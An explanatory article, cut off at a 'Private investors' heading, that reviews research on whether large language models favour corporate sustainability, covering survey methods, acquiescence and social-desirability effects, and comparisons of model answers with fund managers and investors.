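# Pro-sustainability bias in large language models

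## What does it mean for a language model to favour sustainability?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, tend to rate companies' environmental and social programmes highly. Researchers noticed this in early 2023 as part of the political leanings in ChatGPT's answers, and since 2025 they have looked for it in answers to questions about business and investment. A systematic tendency of this kind is a pro-sustainability bias, whether or not the ratings are correct.

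Suppose the purchasing manager at a garden furniture firm has two quotes for a year's supply of steel tube. One supplier charges €1,000,000. The other charges €1,040,000 but emits 400 tonnes less carbon dioxide in filling the order. The manager pastes both quotes into a chatbot and asks which to accept. The chatbot recommends the cleaner supplier and adds a paragraph about reputation and future regulation. Unless the cleaner steel benefits the firm in some other way, following this advice means paying €100 for each tonne of carbon dioxide avoided, a price the manager never mentioned.

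Companies already use models for choices like this. Supply Chain Now's *AI Is Good at Picking Qualified Suppliers* describes firms that use generative AI to work through thousands of pages of supplier proposals, and warns that models are better at checking minimum requirements than at picking the best of the qualified bidders. *A Detailed Study on LLM Biases Concerning Corporate Social Responsibility* (Ontrup, Bush and colleagues, 2025) notes that models are also used for sustainability reports and strategic planning. AlphaGalileo's *Sustainability reports* (2026) presents an open dataset of ten years of European company data, which Kerstin Forster and co-workers built by using models to read published company reports. In finance, *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (Li and Yu, 2025) gathers evidence of how widely models are used. Italian analysts issued fewer forecasts after Italy banned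 ChatGPT, and trading volume drops when ChatGPT goes offline.

### Terms from business and investing

A sustainability initiative is anything a company does to reduce environmental harm or improve people's lives, such as replacing diesel vans with electric ones or paying for safety training at a supplier's factory. Many initiatives count as corporate social responsibility (CSR), which covers what a company does for society beyond its economic and legal duties. For example, a chimney filter counts as CSR only if it is finer than the law requires. Green supply chain management means considering the environment in purchasing, product design, delivery and recycling. The furniture firm would be practising it if it chose the cleaner steel because of its lower emissions.

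Investors use the term ESG for environmental, social and governance matters. Carbon emissions are an environmental matter, workplace injuries are social, and board independence is part of governance. The narrower term "ES performance" excludes governance, so a mining company that has an exemplary board but poisons a river can score well on governance and still have poor ES performance.

Financial materiality is the degree to which a matter affects a company's long-term value. Water shortages are material to a soft-drinks bottler but hardly to a law firm. A matter can be grave for the world and still immaterial in this sense, so the European Union's reporting standards apply a wider test, double materiality, under which companies also report their own effects on people and the environment. The European Commission kept that test in the revised standards it adopted on 3 July 2026, according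 to EY's *European Commission adopts revised ESRS for sustainability reporting*. If a question asks whether an issue is "material" without specifying which kind of materiality is meant, it is therefore ambiguous to a person or a model.

### How developers train a model

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text from a vast body of text, much of it from the web. In post-training, developers shape how it answers. For the first version of ChatGPT, human trainers wrote example answers and OpenAI tuned its model GPT-3.5 on them, according to *The political ideology of conversational AI* (Hartmann, Schwenzow and Witte, 2023). Trainers also ranked alternative answers by quality. OpenAI used these rankings to make a reward model, a separate model that scores answers, and then adjusted the chatbot so that its answers scored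 higher. Some developers take this feedback from another AI system instead of people, as Rozado (2024) notes in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*. A lean towards sustainability could enter through the pretraining text, the example answers or the rankings.

### Three meanings of "bias"

Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, use "bias" neutrally for any "deviation from a standard", although the word usually implies criticism. They point out that the same thing can be biased by one standard and not by another. Work on models and sustainability involves at least three standards: people's answers, the facts, and the user's request.

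Suppose 100 purchasing managers saw the two steel quotes and 40 chose the cleaner supplier, while the chatbot recommended that supplier in 95 of 100 runs. The chatbot then favours sustainability more than those managers do, but it is not necessarily wrong, since the managers may have overlooked something.

Whether an answer departs from the facts does not depend on what people believe. If the chatbot claims that the cleaner steel will earn the firm an extra €40,000, and it won't, the claim is false no matter how many managers also believe it.

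An answer can also be accurate but fail to meet the request. If the manager had asked for the lowest price among lawful suppliers, recommending the more expensive steel would be bad advice even if every statement about emissions were true. Lee, Lopez-Lira and colleagues (2025) raise this problem for investment firms, where recommendations can be unreliable if the preferences embedded in a model differ from the institution's. The stated aim can also justify the greener choice. A firm that has decided to pay up to €150 per tonne of carbon dioxide avoided should buy the cleaner steel if it costs €100 per tonne avoided. A chatbot that recommends it has made no error, although it still leans green compared with the 100 managers. A tilt may or may not lead to an error, which is a judgement that departs from the facts or from the decision-maker's stated aims.

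Whether a model appears to favour sustainability can depend on the standard used to judge it. Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues (2026), in *Greener Than Humans?*, asked 31 models to price one tonne of carbon dioxide emissions, and most answers fell between €50 and €200. Emission permits in the European Union sold for an average of €73.43 in 2025, so many of the answers look green compared with the market price. But the German Environment Agency puts the climate damage at €300 a tonne, and by that measure the same answers are too low.

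Thomas Kelly's book *Bias* treats bias as a systematic departure from a norm. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the counterexample of a basketball referee who always makes the same wrong call, but equally often against both teams, and so is incompetent without favouring either. A language model can resemble this referee if it agrees with almost any statement put to it, a tendency that survey researchers call acquiescence. Two of the models that Ontrup and colleagues tested agreed that ethics is the most important thing for a firm, and also that nothing matters if the shareholders are unhappy. High ratings for sustainability are therefore better evidence that a model favours it when the same model rates something else lower.

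### Factual beliefs and value judgements

The chatbot's recommendation could rest on a factual belief, such as "Customers will pay more for furniture made with this steel", which sales figures can confirm or refute. It could also rest on a value judgement about how much to give up, such as "Avoiding 400 tonnes of emissions is worth €40,000", which sales figures can't settle. In the first case the manager should ask for evidence, and in the second decide whether the firm shares the judgement.

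Some surveys measure beliefs about returns separately from willingness to sacrifice them. For *Sustainable Investing in Practice*, Edmans, Gosling and Jenter (2026) surveyed 509 managers of share portfolios, and Li and Yu later put several of the same questions to language models. One question, about belief, is whether companies with good ES performance will do better or worse than others for shareholders over the long term, on a scale from −2 to +2. Another is how much long-term return the respondent would let a company sacrifice to improve its ES performance, in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). On a holding of €1 million, a sacrifice of 10 basis points comes to €1,000 a year.

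Even here the separation is incomplete, because one answer to the sacrifice question is that no sacrifice is necessary, which is a belief about how business works. Choosing that answer does not show what a manager or model would give up if a sacrifice were needed.

Kunkel and colleagues separated value judgements from factual estimates more directly. They asked models for the economic cost of a tonne of carbon dioxide and, separately, for what emitting it "should" cost. Most models put the economic cost at least as high as the price they said emitters should face, so on this question their value judgements were, if anything, less green than their factual estimates. The researchers are wary of the questions about money, because when they asked how much to invest in preserving ecosystems, the same model's answer could change by orders of magnitude depending on whether the question used billions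 or trillions.

### How researchers question a model

Most of these studies borrow questionnaires that psychologists or economists wrote for people. The simplest format is a rating scale. Ontrup and colleagues gave models statements such as "Social responsibility and profitability can be compatible" and asked for one of nine answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Their instructions ruled out explanations, disclaimers and words like "cannot" and "however". This makes the answers easy to score but removes the qualifications a manager would want to read. Röttger and colleagues (2024) report in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* that early political studies forced a choice in much the same way, and that some did not check whether a change of wording altered the result.

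A scale that is reliable for people may also be unreliable for models. Ontrup and colleagues found that answers to statements meant to measure the same attitude often did not correlate. For the part of the ethics questionnaire about short-term gains, the usual index of consistency was 0.25, while researchers commonly look for about 0.7. For that questionnaire, the team therefore analysed three single statements instead of average scores.

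Asking respondents to rank items prevents them from giving everything high marks, but something has to come last even if every item matters. In the fund managers' survey, respondents ranked six sources of a company's long-term value: strategy and competitive position, operational performance, governance, corporate culture, capital structure, and ES performance. They ranked ES performance sixth, but Edmans, Gosling and Jenter (2025) caution in *Sustainable Investing*, a summary of the survey, that this does not make it immaterial, since many investors see the six as interlinked.

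Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so a single answer is weak evidence of what a model favours. Motoki and colleagues (2023) therefore collected 100 answers to each political question they put to ChatGPT, and Ontrup and colleagues, like Li and Yu, also used 100 runs per model. Researchers can also reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called temperature. Repeated runs of one model are still more like one person answering many times than like a sample of different people. Because the runs agree so closely, even tiny differences between models can be statistically significant, as Ontrup and colleagues acknowledge about their own comparisons.

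A model can be called greener than people only if people have answered the same questions. Their answers serve as a benchmark but are not necessarily correct. Kunkel and colleagues used a survey of 2,552 adults in Germany. Li and Yu used the fund managers' answers and a six-wave survey of American clients of the investment company Vanguard, with about 2,000 responses per wave. They also told each model to answer as a fund manager or private investor at the time of the original survey, to keep it from drawing on later events.

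The result can reverse depending on which people a model is compared with. Isabel Fischer, in Warwick Business School's *Green thinking*, reports a comparison of how four chatbots and Indian survey respondents ranked 23 sustainability concepts. Claude's ranking had a correlation of −0.54 with that of respondents from business and 0.75 with that of respondents from education, where 1 means perfect agreement and −1 a complete reversal.

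### From political quizzes to business questions

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by January 2023 Hartmann and colleagues had tested it on two voting advice applications, which are online quizzes that match voters to parties, and on a general test of political outlook. Their 630 prompts covered 130 distinct statements, most of them repeated with changes of order, tone, wording or language. In the German quiz, ChatGPT's answers matched the Greens most closely, at 72.4 per cent, and the nationalists least, at 38.2 per cent. It agreed, for example, that air traffic should be taxed more. The Greens also came first in the Dutch quiz, and Hartmann and colleagues described the pattern as "pro-environmental, left-libertarian".

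Later studies found that the environment stood out among political topics. *Unveiling Biases in AI* (2025) compared ChatGPT's answers to 16 questions with those of respondents to the European Social Survey, and found a larger lean on environmental sustainability, civil rights and inequality. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) examined political conversations and found that five models framed some subjects, including environmental policy, in almost uniformly liberal terms.

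Agreeing with a tax on flights is different from advising a purchasing manager. *Choosing a Model, Shaping a Future* (Bush, Aksoy and colleagues, 2025) took an organisational perspective and compared five models' answers about sustainability and its relationship with AI. GPT-4o's answers were sceptical that the two are compatible, while those of Meta's LLaMA were optimistic about technology. In August 2025, the same four researchers questioned GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, LLaMA 3.3, Mistral 7B and DeepSeek V3, all now old models, about corporate social responsibility and green supply chains. In November they reported a "general pro-sustainability bias" in all five.

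That phrase gave the subject its name, but the study based it only on high ratings from the models. No managers rated the same practices, so the study could not establish whether people in business would have rated them lower. In December 2025, Li and Yu compared models with human investors and called what they found an "ESG tilt".

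## How highly do models rate companies' environmental and social programmes?

In August 2025, Ontrup and colleagues gave five models two questionnaires, and all five approved of sustainability in both. The first, an ethics questionnaire from 1996, measures how much people think ethics and social responsibility contribute to a company's success. It has 13 statements about profit, long-term gains and short-term gains, rated on a nine-point scale where 5 is neutral. The second, a supply-chain questionnaire, measures environmental cooperation. It has four statements about suppliers and four about customers, rated on a seven-point scale where 4 is neutral.

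The table gives each model's average ratings over 100 runs without a role prompt. Each of the three ethics columns shows the rating for a single statement, and each of the two supply-chain columns shows the average for four statements. Role prompts, which had the models answer as employees of companies with different cultures, changed the ratings a great deal.

| Model | Responsibility and profit can be compatible (1–9) | Ethics is the most important thing for a firm (1–9) | If stockholders are unhappy, nothing else matters (1–9) | Environmental work with suppliers (1–7) | Environmental work with customers (1–7) |
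|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.02 | 7.33 | 2.69 | 6.73 | 6.44 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.86 | 6.82 | 1.81 | 6.98 | 6.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.00 | 8.69 | 6.96 | 5.68 | 5.44 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 8.83 | 9.00 | 7.43 | 5.85 | 5.77 |
| Mistral 7B | 7.12 | 7.03 | 2.86 | 6.01 | 6.00 |

On the nine-point scale, 7 means "somewhat agree", 8 "agree" and 9 "strongly agree". On average, every model at least somewhat agreed that responsibility and profit can be compatible, and DeepSeek chose "agree" in all 100 runs. For cooperation with suppliers, Claude's average rating was within 0.03 of the maximum. DeepSeek had the lowest average, though it was still closer to 6 than to 5.

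Some of these statements are easy to accept, though. One company that treats its workers well and makes money is enough to show that responsibility and profit *can* be compatible, so a person who thinks most such programmes lose money could still answer "strongly agree". The supply-chain statements don't mention costs, so the purchasing manager at the garden furniture firm could call environmental work with suppliers very important and still refuse to pay an extra €40,000 for cleaner steel. High ratings on such statements show approval, but not how much a model would recommend spending.

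The stockholder statement is harder to accept. Claude, GPT and Mistral disagreed with it, while LLaMA and DeepSeek agreed. Ontrup and colleagues suggest that Claude may lean towards stakeholder capitalism, the view that a company should serve its workers, customers and neighbours as well as its owners, and that LLaMA and DeepSeek take a more traditional shareholder-first view. But a shareholder-first view fits poorly with how LLaMA and DeepSeek rated the statement that being ethical and socially responsible is the most important thing a firm can do. LLaMA strongly agreed with it in all 100 runs, and DeepSeek's average score was 8.69.

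### Agreeing with everything

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, cites an estimate that acquiescence has an effect of around 10 per cent in surveys of people. One explanation is that people hesitate to contradict whoever wrote the questionnaire.

Acquiescence would explain the clash in LLaMA's and DeepSeek's answers. But the answers could also be consistent, since a hard-nosed executive might hold that only the owners' satisfaction counts and that ethical conduct is the surest way to secure it. The researchers did not let the models explain their answers, so it is unknown whether the models would have made this argument.

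Psychologists separate acquiescence, the tendency to agree regardless of content, from opinion by using statements that point in opposite directions. An anxious person should agree with "I worry about things" and disagree with "I keep my cool", and someone who agrees with both is probably just agreeing. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, express this in two formulas. F is a respondent's average answer to statements that express a trait, R is the average answer to statements that express its opposite, and m is the midpoint of the scale. The trait score, (F − R) / 2, estimates how far the trait lies from the midpoint, and (F + R) / 2 − m estimates the response bias, which is positive for a respondent who tends to agree. On a nine-point scale, someone who answers 8 to everything has a trait score of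 zero and a response bias of 3, while someone who answers 8 to the trait statements and 2 to their opposites has a trait score of 3 and no response bias.

The statements about ethics and stockholders are not exact opposites, but they are close enough for a rough calculation. With ethics as F and stockholders as R, the averages above give these results:

| Model | Lean towards ethics | Tendency to agree |
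|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.5 | −0.7 |
| GPT-4o | 2.3 | 0.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.1 | −0.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 0.8 | 3.2 |

By this calculation, most of LLaMA's and DeepSeek's apparent support for ethics reflects a general tendency to agree. Claude gave ethics the lowest rating of the five models but has the strongest lean towards it. I would not put much weight on the sizes of these leans, because "nothing else matters" is so extreme that even a moderate respondent would reject it, which exaggerates the lean of Claude, GPT and Mistral.

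The models rank in almost the same order on the supply-chain ratings, with only LLaMA and DeepSeek changing places, but in nearly the reverse order on the uncorrected ethics ratings. With only five models, this may be a coincidence.

The supply-chain ratings also count against the idea that LLaMA and DeepSeek agree with everything. All eight supply-chain statements favour environmental cooperation, so models that always agree should have given the highest ratings, but LLaMA and DeepSeek gave the lowest.

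Braun's experiment gives further reason to doubt that models have a general habit of agreeing. Braun tested five models, including GPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B, on legal texts. The models first chose between two options, such as whether a contract clause was "valid" or "void", and then made the same judgement as a yes-or-no question ("Is this clause valid?"). Acquiescent models would have chosen the first option more often once it became a "yes". In English, all five chose it less often. For GPT-4o, the count fell from 2,129 out of 3,394 to 1,249. When Braun asked instead whether the models *disagreed*, four of the five still leaned towards "no", even though "no" now meant agreement, so they seemed to favour the word itself. The German and Polish versions showed no clear pattern.

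Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item personality test to 56 models, including versions of GPT-5.4, Claude and Grok 4.2. Response bias accounted for 81 to 90 per cent of the variation between models, compared with 9 to 16 per cent of the variation between people. More capable models tended to show less response bias, but it did not disappear. Some models leaned towards agreeing and others towards disagreeing, so a tendency to agree can't alone explain the bias.

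This result mainly weakens comparisons between models, such as the claim that Claude is greener than DeepSeek. It casts less doubt on the finding that all five models gave high ratings, because a bias that raises some models' answers and lowers others' would not normally raise all five. Ontrup and colleagues also give more weight to the shared pattern than to the differences.

Among newer models, the average tendency to agree seems to be small. In *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) gave models the age, job and other details of real Lithuanian employees and had them answer a workplace survey as those employees. The models included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. The median model leaned towards agreement by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread among the human respondents. However, the survey was about work and organisational change, and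 models may behave differently on sustainability.

### Giving the answer that sounds good

Claude, GPT and Mistral agreed with the ethics statement and rejected the stockholder statement, so acquiescence does not explain their answers. Social desirability bias, the tendency to give the answer that sounds good, could explain them, because putting ethics first sounds better than caring only about stockholders. Using opposing statements can't detect this bias, because a person trying to make a good impression would give the same answers as a person who sincerely cared about ethics.

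Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, gave a personality test to nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families. Each model played 50 invented characters and took the test twice, once told to answer honestly and once told to make a really good impression. On an ordinary rating scale, the second instruction moved all nine models towards the more admirable answer on all five personality traits, and all 45 shifts were statistically significant.

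The researchers then had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how desirable each statement sounded, and used the ratings to form 30 pairs of statements that sounded about equally desirable. In the new format, the models had to indicate which statement in a pair described the character better, and by how much. Only four of the 45 shifts remained significant. However, the results matched the characters' assigned personalities somewhat less closely than the rating-scale results did.

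Okada and colleagues told the models to make a good impression, so their experiment shows how easily models can do this on a rating scale, but not how much they do it without being told to. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of such tests, describes evidence that they do it to some extent. In personality tests, models come out as more extraverted and less neurotic. They also avoid reporting less admirable values, such as hedonism, when asked directly, but reveal them when asked indirectly.

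A similar test for sustainability could ask a model to choose between a statement about working with suppliers to cut emissions and one that sounds equally good, such as a statement about paying small suppliers on time. If the model kept choosing the environmental statement, it would probably not be because that statement sounded better. None of the studies of company programmes described here used such matched pairs.

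A business may care less about why models give high ratings than about whether their advice leans the same way. If a chatbot recommends the cleaner steel because that answer sounds good, the furniture firm still pays the extra €40,000. But if models favour sustainability in questionnaires and become more practical when advising purchasing managers, the questionnaires exaggerate the problem.

### Weaknesses of the two questionnaires

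The supply-chain questionnaire has no statements against environmental cooperation, so the formulas for separating opinion from response bias can't be applied to it. Its Cronbach's alpha, the usual index of consistency, was 0.82 for both suppliers and customers, higher than in an earlier study of people. This is weak evidence that a model has a stable attitude to green supply chains, because Meyer and colleagues found that for models alpha depends mostly on how a questionnaire is worded. Across 29 tests of personality and attitudes to risk, the models' answers looked most consistent when all or nearly all the statements pointed the same way, with alphas of 0.85 to 0.96, but showed almost no consistency when about half pointed the other way.

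Ontrup and colleagues also had to reword the statements. The originals described the respondent's own company, for example that "we are working together" with suppliers to reduce environmental impact. A model has no company, so the new version began "It is important to work together". This turned a report of what a company does into an opinion about what matters. A manager whose company ignores the issue might give the original statement a 2 and the new one a 7, so scores from earlier surveys of companies can't serve as a human benchmark for the models' ratings.

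The researchers resorted to reporting three individual statements from the ethics questionnaire, so the ratings of the other ten are not shown. For short-term gains, the models' alpha was 0.25, against 0.64 in the original study of people. For profit and long-term gains, the models' answers were slightly more consistent than people's (0.77 and 0.66, against 0.71 and 0.57). But the answers also did not fall into the three expected groups, and consistency dropped much further when the models played employees.

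The researchers say they chose the statements with the highest factor loadings, which measure how closely a statement is tied to its group. But the analysis produced no loadings for the short-term group, so it is unclear why they chose the stockholder statement. The clash in LLaMA's and DeepSeek's answers depends on that choice. The questionnaire may partly explain the poor fit, since at least one study of people also failed to find the three groups.

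There is another reason to be cautious about Mistral 7B. Kunkel and colleagues excluded a model of that name from their study because its answers depended on the order of the options. In the ethics questionnaire, Mistral's answers to the stockholder statement also varied about twice as much from run to run as those of any other model.

### Newer models

No newer run of either questionnaire appears to have been published by early December 2026. The nearest substitute is a survey by Kunkel and colleagues, which covers the environment in general and includes GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.1. They asked 31 models to respond to 17 statements about feelings and beliefs, and converted the answers to scores from 0 to 10. The scores were between 6 and 10, and 19 models scored above the German average on both feelings and beliefs. Both Grok models were among the six lowest.

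Unlike the supply-chain questionnaire, this one includes some statements sceptical of environmental concerns, such as that people greatly exaggerate the consequences of climate change, or that environmental protection is often a pretext for raising prices. A model that agreed with everything would lose points on these and could not reach the top of the scale, though it would still score above the midpoint because most of the statements are pro-environmental. The survey is therefore better evidence of a pro-environmental leaning than ratings of one-sided statements are, but it does not show how the newer models rate companies' programmes.

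### Sustainability against a rival

A model can rate sustainability highly without ranking it above anything else. *Choosing a Model, Shaping a Future*, an earlier paper by the four researchers behind the two questionnaires, compared sustainability with AI. They used the same models, but with Mistral Large instead of Mistral 7B, and also collected 100 answers to each question.

Much of that study was about whether AI and sustainability are compatible, not whether models favour sustainability. On a six-point scale with a midpoint of 3.5, GPT-4o averaged 2.86 for statements that the two support each other, and LLaMA averaged 5.52. For statements that they conflict, GPT-4o averaged 3.60 and LLaMA 2.70. LLaMA had agreed with both the ethics and the stockholder statements, but here it disagreed with one side. A comparison group of 105 people recruited through social media averaged 4.26 for the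 first set and 4.03 for the second, mildly agreeing with both.

The models also rated AI's effect on some goals more positively than on others. LLaMA gave AI's effect on clean energy, industry and sustainable cities the highest possible rating in every run. All five models rated AI's effect on inequality least positively, with an overall average of 2.83.

The researchers asked five models directly whether AI or sustainability was more important, on a scale from 1 for AI to 6 for sustainability. DeepSeek averaged 3.91, Claude 3.74, GPT-4o 3.62, LLaMA 3.41 and Mistral 3.37. The researchers conclude that all the models considered sustainability more important, but LLaMA and Mistral were slightly below the midpoint of 3.5, and none of the five was far from it.

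In a final task, each model played a decision-maker with a budget of one million to divide between a green supply chain and AI in advertising. All five gave more to the supply chain. DeepSeek gave it 54 per cent, Mistral and GPT-4o 60 per cent, Claude 62 per cent and LLaMA 73 per cent. This is stronger evidence than a high rating, because giving more to the supply chain left less for advertising.

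The researchers take the result as confirmation that the questionnaire answers carry over to practical decisions, but for individual models they carried over poorly. LLaMA was the most optimistic about AI but gave it the least money, and DeepSeek rated the importance of sustainability highest but gave it the smallest share.

The result could also have other explanations. The instructions always put the sustainability budget first, so a tendency to give more to the first item would produce the same result. The models had no figures for what either project would earn. The only alternative was AI in advertising, which may not be very appealing, and a green supply chain might do worse against safer machinery or a pay rise for warehouse staff. The study reports no human answers to the budget task, so it can't show whether managers would have divided the money differently.

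## Do models value sustainability more than investors and the public do?

Li and Yu compared models' answers with those of fund managers and private investors, whereas the questionnaires on company programmes had no human answers for comparison. On average, the models rated sustainability as more profitable than the investors did and expressed more willingness to give up returns for it. But the models differed widely, and two of the newest ranked environmental and social performance lower than fund managers did.

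The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Mistral, and all date from 2025 or earlier. Li and Yu refer to ten models, but their results list twelve.

Of the 509 fund managers in the human survey, 290 ran traditional funds and 219 ran funds marketed as sustainable. Edmans and colleagues acknowledge that sustainable funds are overrepresented. The surveyed managers therefore probably value sustainability more than fund managers in general do, which would make the gap between models and managers look smaller than it is.

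The table compares answers to four questions. The percentage in the last column is the share of managers, or of a model's 100 runs, that gave the most common answer.

| Respondent | Rank of ES performance among six sources of value (6 = least important) | Materiality of ES issues (0–4) | Expected returns of good ES performers (−2 to +2) | Return a company may sacrifice for better ES performance |
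|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund managers | 5.01 | 2.29 | 0.57 | No sacrifice necessary (40%) |
| Average of the models | 4.63 | 2.84 | 1.19 | 1–10 basis points (47%) |
| GPT-5 | 5.23 | 2.29 | 1.00 | 1–10 basis points (99%) |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.00 | 2.10 | 1.00 | No sacrifice necessary (68%) |
| GPT-4o | 4.04 | 2.63 | 1.00 | 1–10 basis points (99%) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 4.30 | 3.62 | 2.00 | No sacrifice necessary (100%) |
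| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.08 | 3.12 | 1.33 | No sacrifice necessary (67%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.00 | 2.38 | 1.00 | 1–10 basis points (100%) |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 3.99 | 2.48 | 1.00 | 1–10 basis points (97%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.00 | 3.38 | 1.00 | 11–50 basis points (100%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.62 | 3.52 | 2.00 | No sacrifice necessary (100%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4.00 | 2.81 | 1.00 | 11–50 basis points (100%) |
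| DeepSeek V3.1 | 4.96 | 3.08 | 1.00 | No sacrifice necessary (90%) |
| Mistral Large | 4.38 | 2.71 | 0.93 | 1–10 basis points (98%) |

### Materiality and expected returns

For the materiality question, the models and the managers rated how much each of eight issues, from employee well-being to pollution, matters to a company's long-term value. The models averaged 2.84 and the managers 2.29. The gap was widest for greenhouse gas emissions (3.41 against 2.50) and ecological impacts (3.16 against 2.23), and it was close to zero for the treatment of suppliers (2.36 against 2.31). On emissions, the models' average was higher than even that of the sustainable funds' managers, which was about 3.0 at most, based on the survey's figures.

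Much of the difference between models and managers comes from GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku. GPT-5's average rating was the same as the managers', and GPT-4.1's was lower. Claude Sonnet 4's average was only slightly higher than the managers', and it rated emissions at 2.00, half a point lower than the managers did.

The models may also have understood the question differently from the managers. Edmans and colleagues told the managers that "ES performance" meant a company's effects on the environment and society, not their effects on the company. This definition excludes, for example, a drought that shuts a bottling plant, which would worry any investor. The prompts and questions that Li and Yu reproduce do not include the definition. A model that counted droughts and floods would have rated environmental issues higher without valuing sustainability any more than the managers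 did.

When asked about long-term shareholder returns, managers expected companies with good ES performance to do slightly better than others (+0.57) and companies with bad ES performance to do slightly worse (−0.70). The models' averages were about twice as far from zero, at +1.19 and −1.22.

Most of the gap between the models and the managers could come from the models' consistency rather than from a stronger belief. For good performers, about 48 per cent of the managers chose "outperform", which scores +1, and 35 per cent expected no difference. A model that gave the managers' most common answer in every run would average +1.00, and eight of the twelve models had exactly that average. The same is true of bad performers, for which half of the managers chose −1. Only GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Flash and, to a lesser degree, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave clearly stronger answers than the typical manager.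 The first two chose the most extreme answer every time.

The models did miss a distinction made by managers of traditional funds, who expected bad performers to lose more (−0.67) than good performers would gain (+0.36). Edmans and colleagues compare this to hygiene, where falling below a basic standard does harm but exceeding it brings little benefit. Eleven of the twelve models gave equal and opposite answers, such as +1 and −1. The distinction would matter to the garden furniture firm, because avoiding a supplier that dumps waste in a river is a different decision from paying extra for one with somewhat lower emissions than a decent competitor.

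### Why rankings give a different picture

Li and Yu state in their introduction that, when ranking six sources of a company's value, every major model gave ES performance substantially greater importance than the managers did. Their results contradict this. GPT-5 ranked it lower than the managers did, and Claude Sonnet 4 ranked it last in every run. GPT-4.1, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek were within 0.05 of the managers' average rank of 5.01. The other seven models ranked it clearly higher.

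Even the difference in average rank, 4.63 against 5.01, may have little to do with sustainability. The models almost always ranked capital structure, a company's mix of debt and shareholders' money, last of the six items. Its average rank was 5.84 among the models and 4.13 among the managers. Ranking one item lower moves others up, so the models' low ranking of capital structure pushes ES performance up.

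The published figures allow a rough correction, which is to take capital structure off the list. About 46 per cent of the managers ranked ES performance last, so it moves up one place for each of them, and the managers' overall average improves from 5.01 to about 4.55. The average improves further with every other manager who ranked capital structure above ES performance. The models' average hardly changes, ending up between 4.51 and 4.55, because most of them already ranked capital structure last. Among the remaining five items, then, the models ranked ES performance about where the managers did, or lower.

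The managers' answers show that an investor can rank ES performance low and still rate ES issues as material. Although 73 per cent of them ranked ES performance fifth or sixth, 85 per cent rated at least one ES issue as material. As one manager of a sustainable fund put it, "A high ESG score/ranking will not rescue a poor business model." Part of the difference may come from the questions, since the ranking treated ES performance as a single item, while the ratings covered eight separate issues. Many managers commented that different issues matter in different industries.

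The models' ratings of ES issues were also only loosely related to their rankings of ES performance, with a correlation of about 0.28 across the twelve models. Claude 3 Haiku, for example, gave the eight issues an average rating of 3.38, one of the highest, but ranked ES performance fifth of six.

The choice of question can even reverse a trend. Li and Yu observe that newer generations of models tend to rank ES performance lower. This fits OpenAI's models, whose ranking of it fell from 4.08 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 5.23 for GPT-5. Google's Gemini also ranked it lower in version 2.5 than in version 2.0, but Gemini's materiality ratings rose from 2.81 to 3.52 between those versions.

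Whether ratings or rankings are the better measure for a company depends on the task. If a manager asks a chatbot which risks deserve a closer look, rating everything highly makes the list longer but does little harm. Dividing a budget is more like ranking, because money spent on one thing is not available for another.

### Giving up returns

The answer options for the question about sacrificing returns were ranges of basis points. For a $1 billion fund, one basis point is $100,000 a year, so the lowest range, 1 to 10 basis points, is $100,000 to $1 million a year, and the next, 11 to 50, is $1.1 million to $5 million. Losses also compound. If the fund would otherwise grow by 7 per cent a year, giving up 10 basis points a year leaves it about $18 million smaller after ten years.

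Only 27 per cent of the managers would tolerate any sacrifice, while the models did so in 64 per cent of their answers. Most of those answers were in the lowest range. The 17 per cent in the range of 11 to 50 basis points came almost entirely from Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which gave that answer in all 100 runs.

These amounts are small compared with the cost of cutting emissions. Edmans and colleagues cite an estimate by Pedersen that changing a company's cost of capital by 50 basis points is equivalent to a carbon tax of $5 a tonne. Proportionally, a change of 10 basis points would be equivalent to $1 a tonne.

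Five of the twelve models mostly answered that no sacrifice was necessary because there is no trade-off, which was also the managers' most common answer. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the models with the highest materiality ratings and the most optimistic forecasts, gave this answer in every run. Their support for sustainability seems to rest on a factual belief that it pays. Claude Sonnet 4, by contrast, ranked ES performance last as a source of value but always accepted a small sacrifice for it. Li and Yu describe the models' stance in general as driven by values, which fits Claude Sonnet 4 much better than Gemini 2.5 Flash.

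The clearest difference between people and models is that no model ever chose "zero – I would not tolerate any sacrifice". A third of the managers did, and among those running traditional funds in the United States the share was 54 per cent. Many explained that they had a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act in their clients' interests. When Edmans and colleagues tested a blunter question, which asked how much return managers would themselves sacrifice, every tester answered zero for this reason. The models had been told to act as portfolio managers, but the role prompt didn't mention clients or legal duties, and the job title alone was apparently not enough to make the models take them into account.

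### Private investors

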